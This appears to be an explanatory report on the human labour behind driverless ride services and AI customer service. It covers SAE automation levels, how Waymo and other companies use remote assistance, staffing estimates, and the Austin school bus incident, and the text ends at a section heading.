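# How much human involvement remains in automated customer service and driverless ride services

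## What does it mean for a service to run without people?

A robotaxi is a taxi that software drives on public roads. Passengers order it through a phone app. An AI customer service agent is a program that talks with customers by chat or phone and can also change a company's records, for example by updating an order or booking an appointment. Companies describe both as automated or autonomous, but both depend on employees whom customers rarely see. These employees send guidance to cars that get stuck, take over conversations from the AI agent, repair vehicles, and write the help articles that the software uses to answer customers.

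Most of the figures that companies publish measure how much service they provide. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, operates in 15 US cities, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). It announced in March 2026 that it was providing 500,000 paid rides a week (Oh, *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*). Salesforce, which sells business software, announced in June 2026 that the AI agent on its own help site had handled 4.3 million inquiries and resolved 70% of them.

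Both figures count output without including any human labor. If people spent an average of one second on each Waymo ride, the total would be about 139 hours a week, or three to four full-time jobs. At one minute per ride, it would be about 8,300 hours a week, or more than 200 full-time jobs. Waymo would report 500,000 weekly rides in either case. Salesforce's figure leaves about 1.3 million inquiries unresolved. Some of those customers may have reached an employee and others may have given up, but the announcement gives no staff hours for either group. In February 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, which wrote *Remote Back Seat Operators*, asked seven US developers of driverless vehicles how often their remote staff step in. All seven refused to disclose it.

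### What SAE Level 4 promises

The common terms for driving automation come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard better known as J3016. SAE International, an association of engineers, wrote the current edition with the International Organization for Standardization.

The central concept in J3016 is the dynamic driving task, meaning all the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic. It includes steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road, responding to events, planning maneuvers, and signaling to other road users. It excludes decisions about where and when to travel, so a dispatcher who sends a car across town is not driving it. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that together can perform the whole task on a sustained basis, even if only under certain conditions.

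J3016 then sorts driving automation into six levels, according to who does what:

- At Levels 0 to 2, a human driver performs at least part of the dynamic driving task, even if that part is only watching the road and correcting the system.
- At Level 3, the automated driving system performs the whole task, but a person must stay ready to take over when the system requests it.
- At Level 4, the system also deals with its own failures. If a component breaks, or the car is about to leave the conditions that its makers designed it for, the system brings the car to a stable stop without anybody's help.
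- At Level 5, the system does all this wherever a typical human driver could reasonably drive.

A ride-hailing car that works only inside a fixed area of a city is one of the standard's own examples of Level 4.

Level 4 therefore means that the system does the driving and handles failures, but not that the car will finish every trip. A Level 4 car that pulls over before an unexpected construction site and waits there for an hour still meets the definition. When the system meets a situation it cannot manage, a person elsewhere can give information or advice to help the car continue. SAE International calls this remote assistance. In one example from the standard, a car stops because an object in its lane appears too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and instructs the system to proceed. The car remains at Level 4 because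 the system still does all the driving.

In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind J3016, uses the example of a driverless car blocked by a double-parked car to distinguish Level 3 from Level 4. To get past, the driverless car has to cross a double yellow line into the oncoming lane. If somebody in the operations center steers it around with a joystick, that is remote driving and the car is Level 3. If the same person sends instructions and the system carries out the maneuver, that is remote assistance and the car is Level 4. The standard itself allows some remote driving at Level 4. It describes a Level 4 delivery vehicle that suffers a failure, parks itself, and then returns to its yard under the control of a remote driver. A system is not Level 4 if it relies on a person to drive or to handle its failures,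 but a remote driver can retrieve the vehicle after it has stopped safely.

According to SAE International, manufacturers assign automation levels based on what they intend a system to do, and no set of tests can conclusively verify those levels. A prototype intended for Level 4 is classed as Level 4 even while a test driver sits at the wheel, ready to intervene. An outsider therefore cannot tell from "Level 4" how many people support a fleet, or even whether the driver's seat is empty.

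### Six types of human involvement

The SAE levels apply only to driving and leave out much of what people do around a driverless car. The following six types of human involvement cover both industries.

| Type of involvement | Driverless rides | AI customer service |
|---|---|---|
| Performing the task | A remote employee steers and brakes the car | An employee answers the customer directly |
| Watching continuously | A safety monitor rides in the car and can stop it | A supervisor follows live conversations and can step in |
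| Answering on request | A remote employee tells the system that an object is safe to drive over | An employee approves a refund, and the AI agent then finishes the conversation |
| Taking over a failed case | A roadside worker drives away a car that cannot continue | An employee receives a conversation that the AI agent could not finish |
| Reviewing afterwards | An engineer studies the recording of a near miss | An employee reads finished conversations and marks wrong answers |
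| Physical and preparatory work | Technicians inspect and repair the cars | Staff write help articles and connect the software to the order system |

Driverless ride companies say their remote staff seldom drive the cars. Tesla is an exception, having told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that its remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. In customer service, however, people still commonly do the work themselves. Salesforce's AI now handles about twice the volume of its human agents, according to CXM's *Salesforce’s AI Agents Now Handle Double the Volume of Its Human Ones*, which would leave people with roughly a third of the total.

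Watching a driverless car is easy to confuse with answering its requests for help, since both can involve a person at a screen far from the car. SAE International distinguishes the two by noting that someone who becomes aware of a ringing telephone has not necessarily been monitoring it. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that the company's remote assistance staff do not continuously monitor any vehicle, but respond to specific requests from the automated driving system, which can use or reject their advice. The British standards body BSI's vocabulary (2023) is stricter about what such staff may do, excluding "any immediate safety critical interventions" from remote assistance.

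There is less evidence on human monitoring of automated customer service. Salesforce (2025) sells a Command Center that lets managers track what their AI agents are doing, but a company can have this tool without anyone watching a given conversation as it happens.

When an employee answers a request, the software then finishes the job, whereas an employee who takes over a case finishes it themselves. When a customer of a company that uses Salesforce's new Help Agent asks for a human, the software passes the context of the conversation to the service team, and an employee carries on from there. In *Zendesk CEO says AI is already doing up to 90% of its customer service* (Tutova, 2026), Tom Eggemeier, chief executive of the customer service software company Zendesk, says that 10% or 20% of interactions at Zendesk's most advanced customers go to humans. One incident on the road can also involve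 several types of work, with a remote employee answering the car's request, a specialist from Waymo's Event Response Team coordinating with the fire department, and somebody repairing the car.

Software can do some of the reviewing as well. Zendesk, for instance, uses AI to check whether a closed conversation addressed the customer's problem. So when a company reports that it reviews all its conversations, this does not necessarily mean that employees read them.

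Physical and preparatory work is the least visible in volume figures because it rarely belongs to any single ride or conversation. SAE International's list of the functions involved in running a driverless fleet includes checking that vehicles are ready for service, dealing with police and emergency responders, and maintenance. In customer service, much of the work comes before the first conversation. While promoting a product that is easier to set up, Salesforce conceded that building an AI agent on its platform had been "real work" because each company had to connect its own knowledge, define the actions the agent could take and set up every channel separately. The new product shifts part of this work to Salesforce, but someone still has to write the articles it relies on.

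### Why the type matters as well as the amount

How many cars or customers one person can serve depends heavily on the type of involvement. Suppose each car in a fleet of 100 sends one request every two hours, and each request takes a minute to answer. That is 50 requests an hour, or 50 minutes of work. One person could almost handle this, but requests arrive at irregular times, so a company that wants quick answers would need a second person. If someone had to watch every car instead, the fleet would need 100 people at a time, or 25 if each could safely watch four cars.

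Better software also affects the two kinds of work differently. If an update halves the number of requests, it halves the work of answering them, but the work of watching stays the same until the company decides it can stop. A move from watching to answering can therefore change the economics of a service more than years of gradual improvement within either arrangement. Waymo reported about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. Not all of those vehicles are on the road at once, but 70 people could hardly watch the ones that are.

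The drawback of this efficiency is that a person who only answers requests learns only of the problems that trigger one, and so can miss undetected software mistakes that a person watching could catch. The AVSC (2023), an industry safety group, calls the conditions in which a vehicle can request remote assistance "triggers." An automated driving system that misreads a road sign with high confidence, or an AI agent that gives a customer a fluent but wrong answer, may never reach a trigger. A low rate of requests can therefore mean either that the software handles nearly everything or that it fails to detect some of its own errors.

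### Three questions behind "fully automated"

Organizations that write rules for vehicles disagree about what "fully automated" means. SAE International considers the term incorrect for a Level 4 car that can drive only within one city center, and reserves "full driving automation" for Level 5. It also avoids "autonomous", partly because it considers "cooperative" a better description of a system that depends on communication with outside parties. EU Regulation 2022/1426 uses the term "fully automated vehicle" but also provides for a "remote intervention operator" outside the vehicle. This operator may carry out some tasks but may not drive, as the French transport directorate DGITM (2024) explains.

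Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether a person acted, whether the service would have failed without that person, and who is responsible for the result.

The company that holds the logs can check whether a person acted, but published totals can obscure this. Zendesk's new pricing, for example, counts a conversational outcome when an issue is resolved "whether by AI, a human, or both", so readers cannot tell from the number of outcomes alone how many involved an employee.

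It is harder to tell whether the service would have failed without a person, because that did not happen. A person may act without making a difference, as when a remote assistant confirms a path that the system would have chosen anyway or an employee repeats an answer that the AI agent has already given. People can also be necessary without acting. A robotaxi can complete a ride without requesting help, even though its operator would never have sent it out with the remote assistance center closed. Figures for the software's share of the work have a similar weakness. In mid-2025 Salesforce's AI agent was resolving 84% of customer queries, yet the number of support cases had fallen by only 5%, according to VentureBeat's *Salesforce used AI to cut support load by 5%*. One possible explanation is that many of those queries would never have reached an employee.

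The meaning of "failed" also matters. The developers told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that their systems can perform all driving tasks safely without remote assistance. Several also said that their cars will typically pull over if they cannot reach remote staff in time, which the senator's office took as a sign of how much the cars rely on them. Both can be right, because a car that stops safely whenever it loses contact does not need remote staff to avoid a crash but does need them to finish the trip. The harder cases are those where the car cannot reach a safe stop without advice, or follows advice that is wrong.

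When a remote assistant gives a driverless car wrong information, it can be unclear who is responsible for the result. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Under SAE's J3016 standard, the automated driving system was performing the dynamic driving task, since the person only gave advice. But J3016 describes technical roles and does not settle legal ones. Blame could fall on the employee who gave the wrong information, the developers of the system that accepted it, or the company that put the two together. French rules, as DGITM describes them, address part of this problem in advance by distinguishing the operator who carries out a remote intervention from a supervisor who is responsible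 for verifying that staff follow the procedures.

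## What happens when a driverless car asks a person for help?

A driverless car typically sends a request for help when its software cannot confidently interpret something, such as traffic cones in an odd pattern. The most detailed public accounts of what happens next are letters that seven US developers wrote to Senator Edward J. Markey in February and March 2026. His office published them in a single file, which begins with the letter from the driverless truck company Aurora (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). According to the letters, remote staff at every company except Tesla can only advise the automated driving system.

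### A Waymo request from start to finish

Waymo's cars request help in more situations than SAE International's definition of remote assistance covers. In its letter to the senator, Waymo said a car may request more context even when it could confidently proceed. A count of requests would therefore overstate how often the cars are stuck. Some requests have little to do with driving, such as checking whether the car is clean or whether someone is still inside.

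Software sends each request to an available remote assistant whom Waymo has certified for that kind of request. Assistants earn each certification separately, after practicing on recordings of real events and passing a test, and their accounts give them access only to the tools they have qualified to use. A new employee might therefore be able to check cabins for litter but not suggest a path for the car.

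The remote assistant sees live video from the car's exterior cameras next to a 3D picture of what the car has detected around it, according to *Fleet response*, Waymo's 2024 explanation of the process. Having both views is useful because a mismatch between the street and the software's interpretation of it may be the reason for the request. The assistant can also rewind the video to see how the situation arose.

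In most exchanges, the car asks a question and a remote assistant answers it. At a construction site, the car might ask which lane the cones are meant to close. A remote assistant can also ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path for it to follow. Waymo gives the example of a narrow street where a car and a truck blocked each other. Its cars do not normally drive across private driveways, but a remote assistant's guidance helped the car make enough room for the truck to get through.

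While a person looks at the scene, the automated driving system keeps driving and trying to resolve the problem itself. Waymo says its cars resolve the "vast majority" of requests before a person answers. This is plausible, since a van blocking a lane may drive off within a minute. But Waymo gives no percentage, and these requests can still use staff time, because a remote assistant may already be studying the video when the problem disappears. The requests that people do answer are likely to be harder than average, because neither waiting nor the car's own sensors resolved them.

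The system checks a remote assistant's advice against current conditions before acting on it. In one of Waymo's videos, a remote assistant suggests a route, but the car waits because a bicyclist is about to cross the route. Once the road is clear, the car backs up to make space, then rejoins the road when the assistant proposes it. If advice does not get a car moving, Waymo may have to send roadside staff to drive it away.

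Waymo says the average time between a request and the delivery of advice is "a matter of seconds". The remote assistant then returns to a shared pool to wait for the next request, which will probably come from a different car. Nobody follows a car through its whole trip, so if the same car needs help again ten minutes later, the person who answers may know nothing about the earlier problem.

More serious events go to Waymo's Event Response Team, a group of senior remote assistants all based in the United States. They respond to collisions, talk to police and passengers, arrange towing and collect the data that regulators require. In Santa Monica, California, for example, a Waymo car traveling at 17 mph braked but hit a student on foot, causing minor injuries. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a remote assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car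 to the curb, where it stayed until police arrived.

The Event Response Team also has a tool that comes close to remote driving, meant for a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road. A team member can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph for a short distance, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of traffic. Waymo wrote in February 2026 that it had never used the tool outside training.

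### How the other companies divide the work

Amazon's Zoox wrote in a letter that its remote staff monitor the fleet but are not "in the loop" until a car asks for help. Waymo says its own staff do not monitor its fleet. Zoox did not specify what its monitoring involves. If employees watch the cars' surroundings, they could notice a mistake that the software has missed. If they only watch a map showing each car's status, they are doing much the same job as Waymo's staff. Once a car asks for help, Zoox's staff can see and hear what its sensors pick up and see the system's planned next action.

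At May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles and taxis, the software often proposes a solution. Remote staff suggest or approve driving choices outside the vehicle's pre-approved behavior, and the system can still reject, adjust or delay what they approve. Similarly, a Motional car stops and sends a description of the situation with a proposed plan. A remote employee can approve the plan or replace it, for example with two lane changes to get around a blocked pickup area. Approving a plan is probably quicker than working one out, but a person who approves nearly every plan may stop checking them carefully.

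Motional is also the only one of the seven to give figures on what its requests are about. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions concerned unusual static obstacles; by early 2026, about 6% did. Motional credits improvements in how its cars change lanes and avoid obstacles. It does not give the total number of interactions, so the figures show that the mix of requests changed but not how far the number of requests fell.

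Aurora, whose trucks travel at freeway speed, requires that a truck stay safe even if nobody answers its request for help, for example by pulling off the freeway. Nuro, which develops driving systems for other companies' vehicles, limits its remote staff to "structured input" that the system can override.

Tesla gives its remote staff much more control than the others do. They can nudge a car a short distance forward or backward, lock and unlock its doors, restart its systems and change its destination. They can also drive it, which Tesla calls a last resort. They can take control only when the car is going 2 mph or less and its automated driving system grants access, and they cannot then drive it faster than 10 mph. This is meant to get a car out of a bad position without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it.

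These limits reduce the harm a remote driver can do, but they have not prevented crashes. In July 2025, a remote driver in Austin, Texas, took over a stopped Tesla and drove it up a curb and into a metal fence at 8 mph, slightly injuring the safety monitor, according to WIRED's *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes—and the Humans Involved*. In January 2026, another Tesla hit a construction barricade at 9 mph under remote control. Both cars had a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. When Tesla wrote to the senator on March 26, 2026, after both crashes, it did not answer his question about every crash in which remote staff had played a part. Motional replied that it had had no such crash or near miss.

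A third Tesla crash followed in Houston in May, when a remote operator tried to get a car out of a dead-end road and drove it into a tree stump. Tesla's report to regulators describes the automated driving system as "being supported remotely" at the time, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). This was the first crash that Tesla coded as remote operation, so a search for that code in the earlier reports would have found no remote-driving crashes.

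### Why delay matters more for remote driving

Latency here means the time a signal takes to travel between the vehicle and the remote employee, excluding the time the employee needs to think. The table gives the one-way figures from the companies' letters and their later correspondence with Senator Edward J. Markey's office.

| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US centers | 150 milliseconds | Not published |
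| Waymo, centers abroad | 250 milliseconds | Not published |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | Not published |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds from car to employee, 80 milliseconds back | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 milliseconds |
| Aurora | Not published | Not published |
| Tesla | Not published | Not published |

A remote driver sees slightly delayed video, and a command to brake takes time to reach the car. With a delay of 150 milliseconds each way, a car going 30 mph travels about 13 feet between an event on the road and the earliest moment remote braking could take effect, not counting the driver's reaction time. At 10 mph, the car travels a little over 4 feet in that time, which helps explain why Tesla set its limit so low. The senator's office cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make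 remote driving dangerous, but found no research or federal standard that sets a comparable limit for remote assistance.

Delay matters less when a person only advises the car, because the car does its own braking. If a remote assistant identifies an object as an empty bag, that answer will still be correct a quarter of a second later, and the car can stop on its own if a pedestrian steps out in the meantime. The extra 100 milliseconds on Waymo's connection to the Philippines, which the senator's office objects to, are small compared with the seconds a person needs to understand a scene and reply.

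Those seconds are the more serious delay, because a traffic light can change while the remote assistant is still looking at it. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (2025), Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for more than 25 years, estimates that a person stepping into a chaotic scene may need 45 seconds or a minute to understand what is happening. Remote staff also cannot feel the car move or hear where a sound comes from, and the video may be poor at night. Waymo's average of a few seconds does not contradict Koopman's estimate, because the average includes simple tasks such as cleanliness checks. A figure for the slowest and most complicated requests would be more informative.

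Latency matters most for Tesla because its staff can drive the cars remotely, but the company gave the senator no figure. It wrote that its software checks the quality of the connection before accepting a remote driver's commands.

### The school bus in Austin

All seven companies assured the senator that their systems would not follow dangerous advice. An incident on January 12, 2026 tested that assurance. The account below comes from the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

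At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, which under Texas law means traffic must stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo car asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by before a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, as did a car behind it, and nobody was hurt.

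The remote assistant's answer was wrong, and the NTSB has not yet explained why the assistant gave it. The senator's office raised the possibility that a slow connection had given the assistant outdated information. That seems unlikely, because the assistant was in the United States, where Waymo's typical latency is 150 milliseconds, and the bus kept its stop arms out until after the Waymo car had passed.

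The incident shows that Waymo's system can act on bad advice, and the wording of the question helps explain how. A car can check a suggested path against its own sensors, as in the video with the bicyclist, because it can detect a bicyclist without help. In Austin, the car asked about the thing it was unsure of, so it had little independent evidence to reject the answer. The collision check does not necessarily catch a false statement about a traffic signal, which can still lead to a collision if, for instance, a child crosses in front of the bus and comes into view too late.

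The senator's summary somewhat overstates what Waymo promised. Waymo wrote that its system can reject suggestions and is designed to refuse unsafe paths, which is consistent with what happened in Austin. Zoox made a stronger promise, that its robotaxi "would not act upon any resulting guidance that conflicts with reality", but no system could guarantee that for facts it cannot establish itself.

Companies could reduce the risk by requiring a second person to confirm any answer that releases a car from a legally required stop. A mistaken "yes" would have made the Waymo car wait briefly, whereas the mistaken "no" sent it past a bus that was loading children. According to its letter, Waymo instead withdraws a remote assistant's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining before the assistant returns to live work. In August 2026, the industry group AVSC (2026) published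 a best practice on training remote assistants and on the human factors that affect their performance.

Remote assistants are not to blame for all of Waymo's trouble with school buses. In December 2025, a month before the incident, Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, that it was recalling 3,067 cars to update their software because of similar cases. In November 2026, NHTSA began to review whether that update had worked, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo said it had finished the update. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (2026) reports that schools in Austin counted 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. Waymo replied that it had not received a school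 bus citation since March.

Without the request logs, outsiders cannot tell how many of these cars asked a person before driving on. The remedy depends on this, because any car that passes a bus needs better software, but one that does so because a person gave it a wrong answer also needs a better way of asking.

### Is advice part of driving?

The companies' letters treat remote assistance as separate from driving. Koopman thinks it should count as driving whenever the advice makes a car move. His *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* describes an earlier Waymo case. In January 2024, a remote assistant in effect told a car in San Francisco that a red light was green. The car entered the intersection, and a moped rider with the right of way fell and slid, presumably while trying to avoid it. No injuries were reported. Koopman argues that whoever decides to enter an intersection on red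 would normally count as the driver, and that the remote assistant made that decision here.

Koopman lists other decisions that remote staff might make, depending on the company. They might interpret hand signals from somebody directing traffic, judge whether a shape on the road is a person, or decide whether a car can safely move after a crash that may have involved a pedestrian. He focuses on whether the staff member's decision can hurt somebody, even if that staff member has no steering wheel.

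The companies base their reply on two documents, which Waymo cites in its letter. Under SAE International's J3016, the system still does all the driving while a person assists it, whereas a remote driver can overrule its steering and braking. AVSC's best practice likewise describes remote assistance as guidance without direct control. AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* explains one of AVSC's examples, in which temporary lane markings lead onto the shoulder of a road. A car would not normally drive there, so it asks a person, who confirms that it may proceed. The person has no duty to watch for danger and step in.

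In that article, Koopman called the AVSC document "useful and timely". He said that frequent requests for help might make a service less economical but were not in themselves a safety problem, and that the danger was a confused car that failed to ask. His later criticism is mainly about cars that ask and get a wrong answer.

J3016 gives both sides some support. Its list of driving subtasks includes recognizing and classifying objects and events, and it defines remote driving as performing "part or all" of the driving task. Deciding whether a bus has active signals requires recognition, so on a literal reading the person in Michigan was doing part of the driving. Yet the standard's own example of remote assistance is a person who recognizes an empty bag, which is also classification. SAE International appears to count people as driving only if they have authority over the car's movements,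 whatever information they supply. On that reading, the companies are right that their staff assist. The Austin incident fits this definition of assistance perfectly, but the definition cannot establish that assistance is harmless.

Waymo's representative told a Senate hearing in February 2026 that the vehicle is always "in charge" of the driving task. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman objects that a vehicle can be in charge of the task while somebody else does part of it. Waymo also described the remote assistant's information as one additional input, and Koopman replies that an accelerator pedal is an input too. He suggests that a Waymo car could be classed as Level 2 for the few tens of seconds in which it waits for help. This is the weakest part of his case, because Level 2 requires a driver who watches the road and corrects the system. A person who answers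 a single question does neither, so under Koopman's classification nobody would be able to perform the driver's role during those seconds.

The British vocabulary from BSI divides the work differently. It counts a person as a remote driver if they do any one of several things from out of sight of the vehicle, including steering, accelerating, releasing a brake, or monitoring the road to make an immediate safety-critical intervention. Tesla's last resort clearly qualifies. Zoox's monitoring would qualify only if its staff were expected to prevent crashes, and the company says they are not.

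Regulators at the United Nations have also struggled with the wording. One proposal, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would replace a statement saying that the working group had failed to agree on definitions. The new wording describes remote intervention as support for "tactical functions" while the automated driving system performs the entire driving task. But J3016, which the proposal cites, includes tactical functions in the driving task. A person would therefore be helping with a task that the system is supposedly performing in full, which is the point in dispute between Koopman and the companies.

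The term used for the remote employee could affect who pays for an accident. If a statute treats that employee as the driver, courts can apply familiar negligence law to the employee and their employer, according to a legal analysis in Yoshida's *Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question*. If the software is the driver, an injured person would more likely have to bring a product liability claim against the manufacturer, which the companies prefer. In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, Koopman considers who is accountable more important than what the standards call the employee.

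In his essay on remote assistants, he proposes holding the manufacturer responsible whenever the computer is driving, including when it accepts bad advice. This would not require anyone to call remote assistants drivers. He argues against blaming individual employees, who could end up answering for a system that they did not design and could barely see through. His proposal would also fit the companies' own description of their technology. If the system makes the final decision on every suggestion, the manufacturer can reasonably be held responsible for the ones it accepts.

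French guidance from DGITM requires the developer of a transport system that relies on remote intervention to operate safely to include that intervention in the safety demonstration, whatever the intervention is called. For a car like the one in Austin, the developer would have to show how often remote assistants answer such questions wrongly and what the car does when they are wrong.

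## How many people supervise a robotaxi fleet?

Waymo told Senator Edward J. Markey that it has about 70 remote assistants on duty. None of the other six companies that replied to him gave a number. Comparing Waymo's figure with its weekly rides and miles gives a rough idea of how much human attention its cars receive. The same calculation would mean little for a fleet with safety monitors in the cars, because the monitors do much of what remote staff would otherwise do. It is therefore necessary to identify which miles are driverless first.

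### Which reported miles are driverless?

In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services in the state, Waymo reported more than 450,000 "rider only" trips a week for paying members of the public. That wording excludes free test rides and trips with an employee at the wheel. By November 2026 the total was more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million driverless miles by the end of June. They add about 50 million every quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), which is a little under 4 million a week.

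Robotaxis drive many of their miles without a passenger. The CPUC divides a robotaxi's working time into three periods: waiting for a ride request, driving to the pickup, and carrying the passenger. According to state figures analyzed in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026), Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California and completed 4.08 million rides in the third quarter of 2026. The cars were empty for 47.9% of those miles, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. On average, they drove 8.2 miles for each ride, with a passenger on board for only 4.25 of them. An empty car can still get stuck behind a delivery van, so any calculation about remote assistance should include the empty miles.

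Companies reached these volumes only recently. In the three months to May 2024, all companies together reported just over 2 million driverless miles in California passenger service, according to CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). Waymo alone now drives about 16 times as many miles there.

Tesla's figures need more care because the company calls its service fully autonomous even though the cars may have an employee on board. In its letter to the senator, Tesla said it had operated a "fully autonomous rideshare service" in Austin since June 2025, but the two Tesla cars that crashed under remote control in July 2025 and January 2026 each had a safety monitor behind the wheel.

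Tesla also publishes a count of "unsupervised" miles, which is closer to a count of driverless miles. In July 2026 its head of AI reported more than 380,000 of these miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). On September 3 the company announced that it had passed one million, which *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) describes as miles without a safety monitor in the vehicle. In the roughly six weeks between the announcements, Tesla added about 100,000 unsupervised miles a week, or one for every 40 that Waymo drove.

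The change in Austin seems to have been gradual. As late as August 20, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported only that the fleet there appeared to be operating without supervision. A mile counts as unsupervised if nobody is monitoring from inside the car, even if an employee were following in a second car, ready to step in. A service run that way would need more staff than an ordinary taxi.

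Tesla's cars in California have drivers, so its rides in the San Francisco Bay Area do not count as driverless service. In questions to the industry in January 2026, a CPUC judge cited Tesla as an example of "a drivered vehicle offering an AV/driverless feature" (reproduced in Waymo, 2026). In August 2026, Waymo was still the only company running a paid robotaxi service in the state, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*.

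At that time, Zoox, Nuro and the Chinese company WeRide held California pilot permits, which do not allow them to charge fares. The state issues pilot permits for cars with and without a safety driver, so not every pilot mile is necessarily driverless. News outlets reported Zoox's first paid rides the same month, but those rides must have taken place outside California.

The only other robotaxi services close to Waymo's size are in China. The largest is Apollo Go, for which Baidu reported 3.1 million fully driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025. Waymo provided 4.08 million in California alone a year later.

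### What 70 remote assistants amount to

On February 17, 2026, Waymo reported that it had 70 people on duty "at any given time", including the Event Response Team, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. The fleet drove more than 4 million miles and provided more than 400,000 rides a week. In a letter to the senator the same day, Waymo specified that the miles were "fully autonomous".

If 70 is the average around the clock, Waymo pays for 70 × 168 = 11,760 hours of remote assistance a week. Dividing by the rides and miles gives:

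- about 1.8 minutes of staff time per ride
- about 340 miles driven per hour of staff time.

Waymo's cars drove about 10 miles for every ride, including the empty miles. At an average of 15 mph, a human driver would need 40 minutes to cover that distance. The 1.8 minutes of remote assistance per ride is less than a twentieth of that. It includes the time remote assistants spend waiting for requests, so they spend even less time helping.

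The result depends on what "on duty" means. Interiano's file of company letters shows that remote staff at May Mobility take 80 minutes of breaks in an 8.25-hour working day. If Waymo's 70 include people on similar breaks, the time available falls to about 1.5 minutes per ride. The number on duty probably also varies, since Waymo plans its staffing by forecasting requests by city and time of day. If 70 were a daytime figure and the true average were 50, the result would be 1.3 minutes of staff time per ride and 476 miles driven for each hour of staff time. These adjustments don't change the overall conclusion.

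Keeping 70 remote assistants on duty day and night takes about 290 people working 40 hours a week, and more once holidays and training are included. Reading 70 as the number of people Waymo employs for this work would therefore be a more serious mistake. Waymo describes overlapping nine-hour shifts, such as 5 a.m. to 2 p.m. and 1 p.m. to 10 p.m., and remote assistants have to requalify every six months. About half of them work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. The larger number is the better one for comparing remote assistants with the taxi drivers they might replace, since taxi drivers also work in shifts.

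The figure of 70 also excludes other people who deal with cars on the road. Waymo has a separate Rider Support team, which contacts passengers when a trip is interrupted, and a team of incident managers on call day and night. Waymo says remote assistants are a "relatively small portion" of the staff who support its fleet, most of whom clean, charge, repair and guard the cars.

Waymo does not appear to have published a newer staffing figure, so the February one has to be compared with February's rides. Spreading the same 70 people's time over the 500,000 weekly rides of later months would give 1.4 minutes per ride. The apparent efficiency gain of a fifth would be real only if Waymo had hired nobody since February.

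### Why "one person per 43 cars" is misleading

Dividing 3,000 vehicles by 70 people gives about 43 cars per remote assistant. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* uses the same two numbers to argue that the system handles "the vast majority of driving situations on its own". But the 3,000 include cars that don't need help with traffic because they are charging, being cleaned, waiting for repairs or parked overnight.

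Waymo's mileage gives a better estimate. Four million miles a week is about 23,800 miles an hour across the whole fleet. The number of cars needed to cover that distance depends on their average speed, including time spent at traffic lights:

| Average speed | Cars moving at once | Moving cars per remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | about 1,590 | about 23 |
| 25 mph | about 950 | about 14 |

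Waymo does not publish its average speed. City driving would bring it closer to the lower figure, and freeway driving closer to the higher one. Either way, each person covers between a third and just over half as many cars as the simple ratio would indicate. These figures are also weekly averages. Each remote assistant may have many more moving cars on a Saturday evening than at four in the morning, and how long a car waits for an answer depends on the load during those busy hours.

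The corrected ratio does support part of Human Progress' argument. If each remote assistant handles one car at a time and never pauses, 23 moving cars per assistant means that each car can get attention for at most about 4% of its driving time on average. With 14 cars per assistant, the limit is about 7%. Remote employees therefore cannot be driving Waymo's cars most of the time, or even watching each one closely. This is the firmest conclusion the staffing figure allows, and it does not depend on Waymo's description of the work.

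Even with only 70 people for 3,000 cars, Waymo's cars could ask for help often. Difficult moments on a trip are short, so a small share of the time could include most of them. The 1.8 minutes of staff time per ride would be enough for three 30-second answers, so a service with the same staffing could depend on people on every trip.

### Why staffing does not reveal how often cars ask

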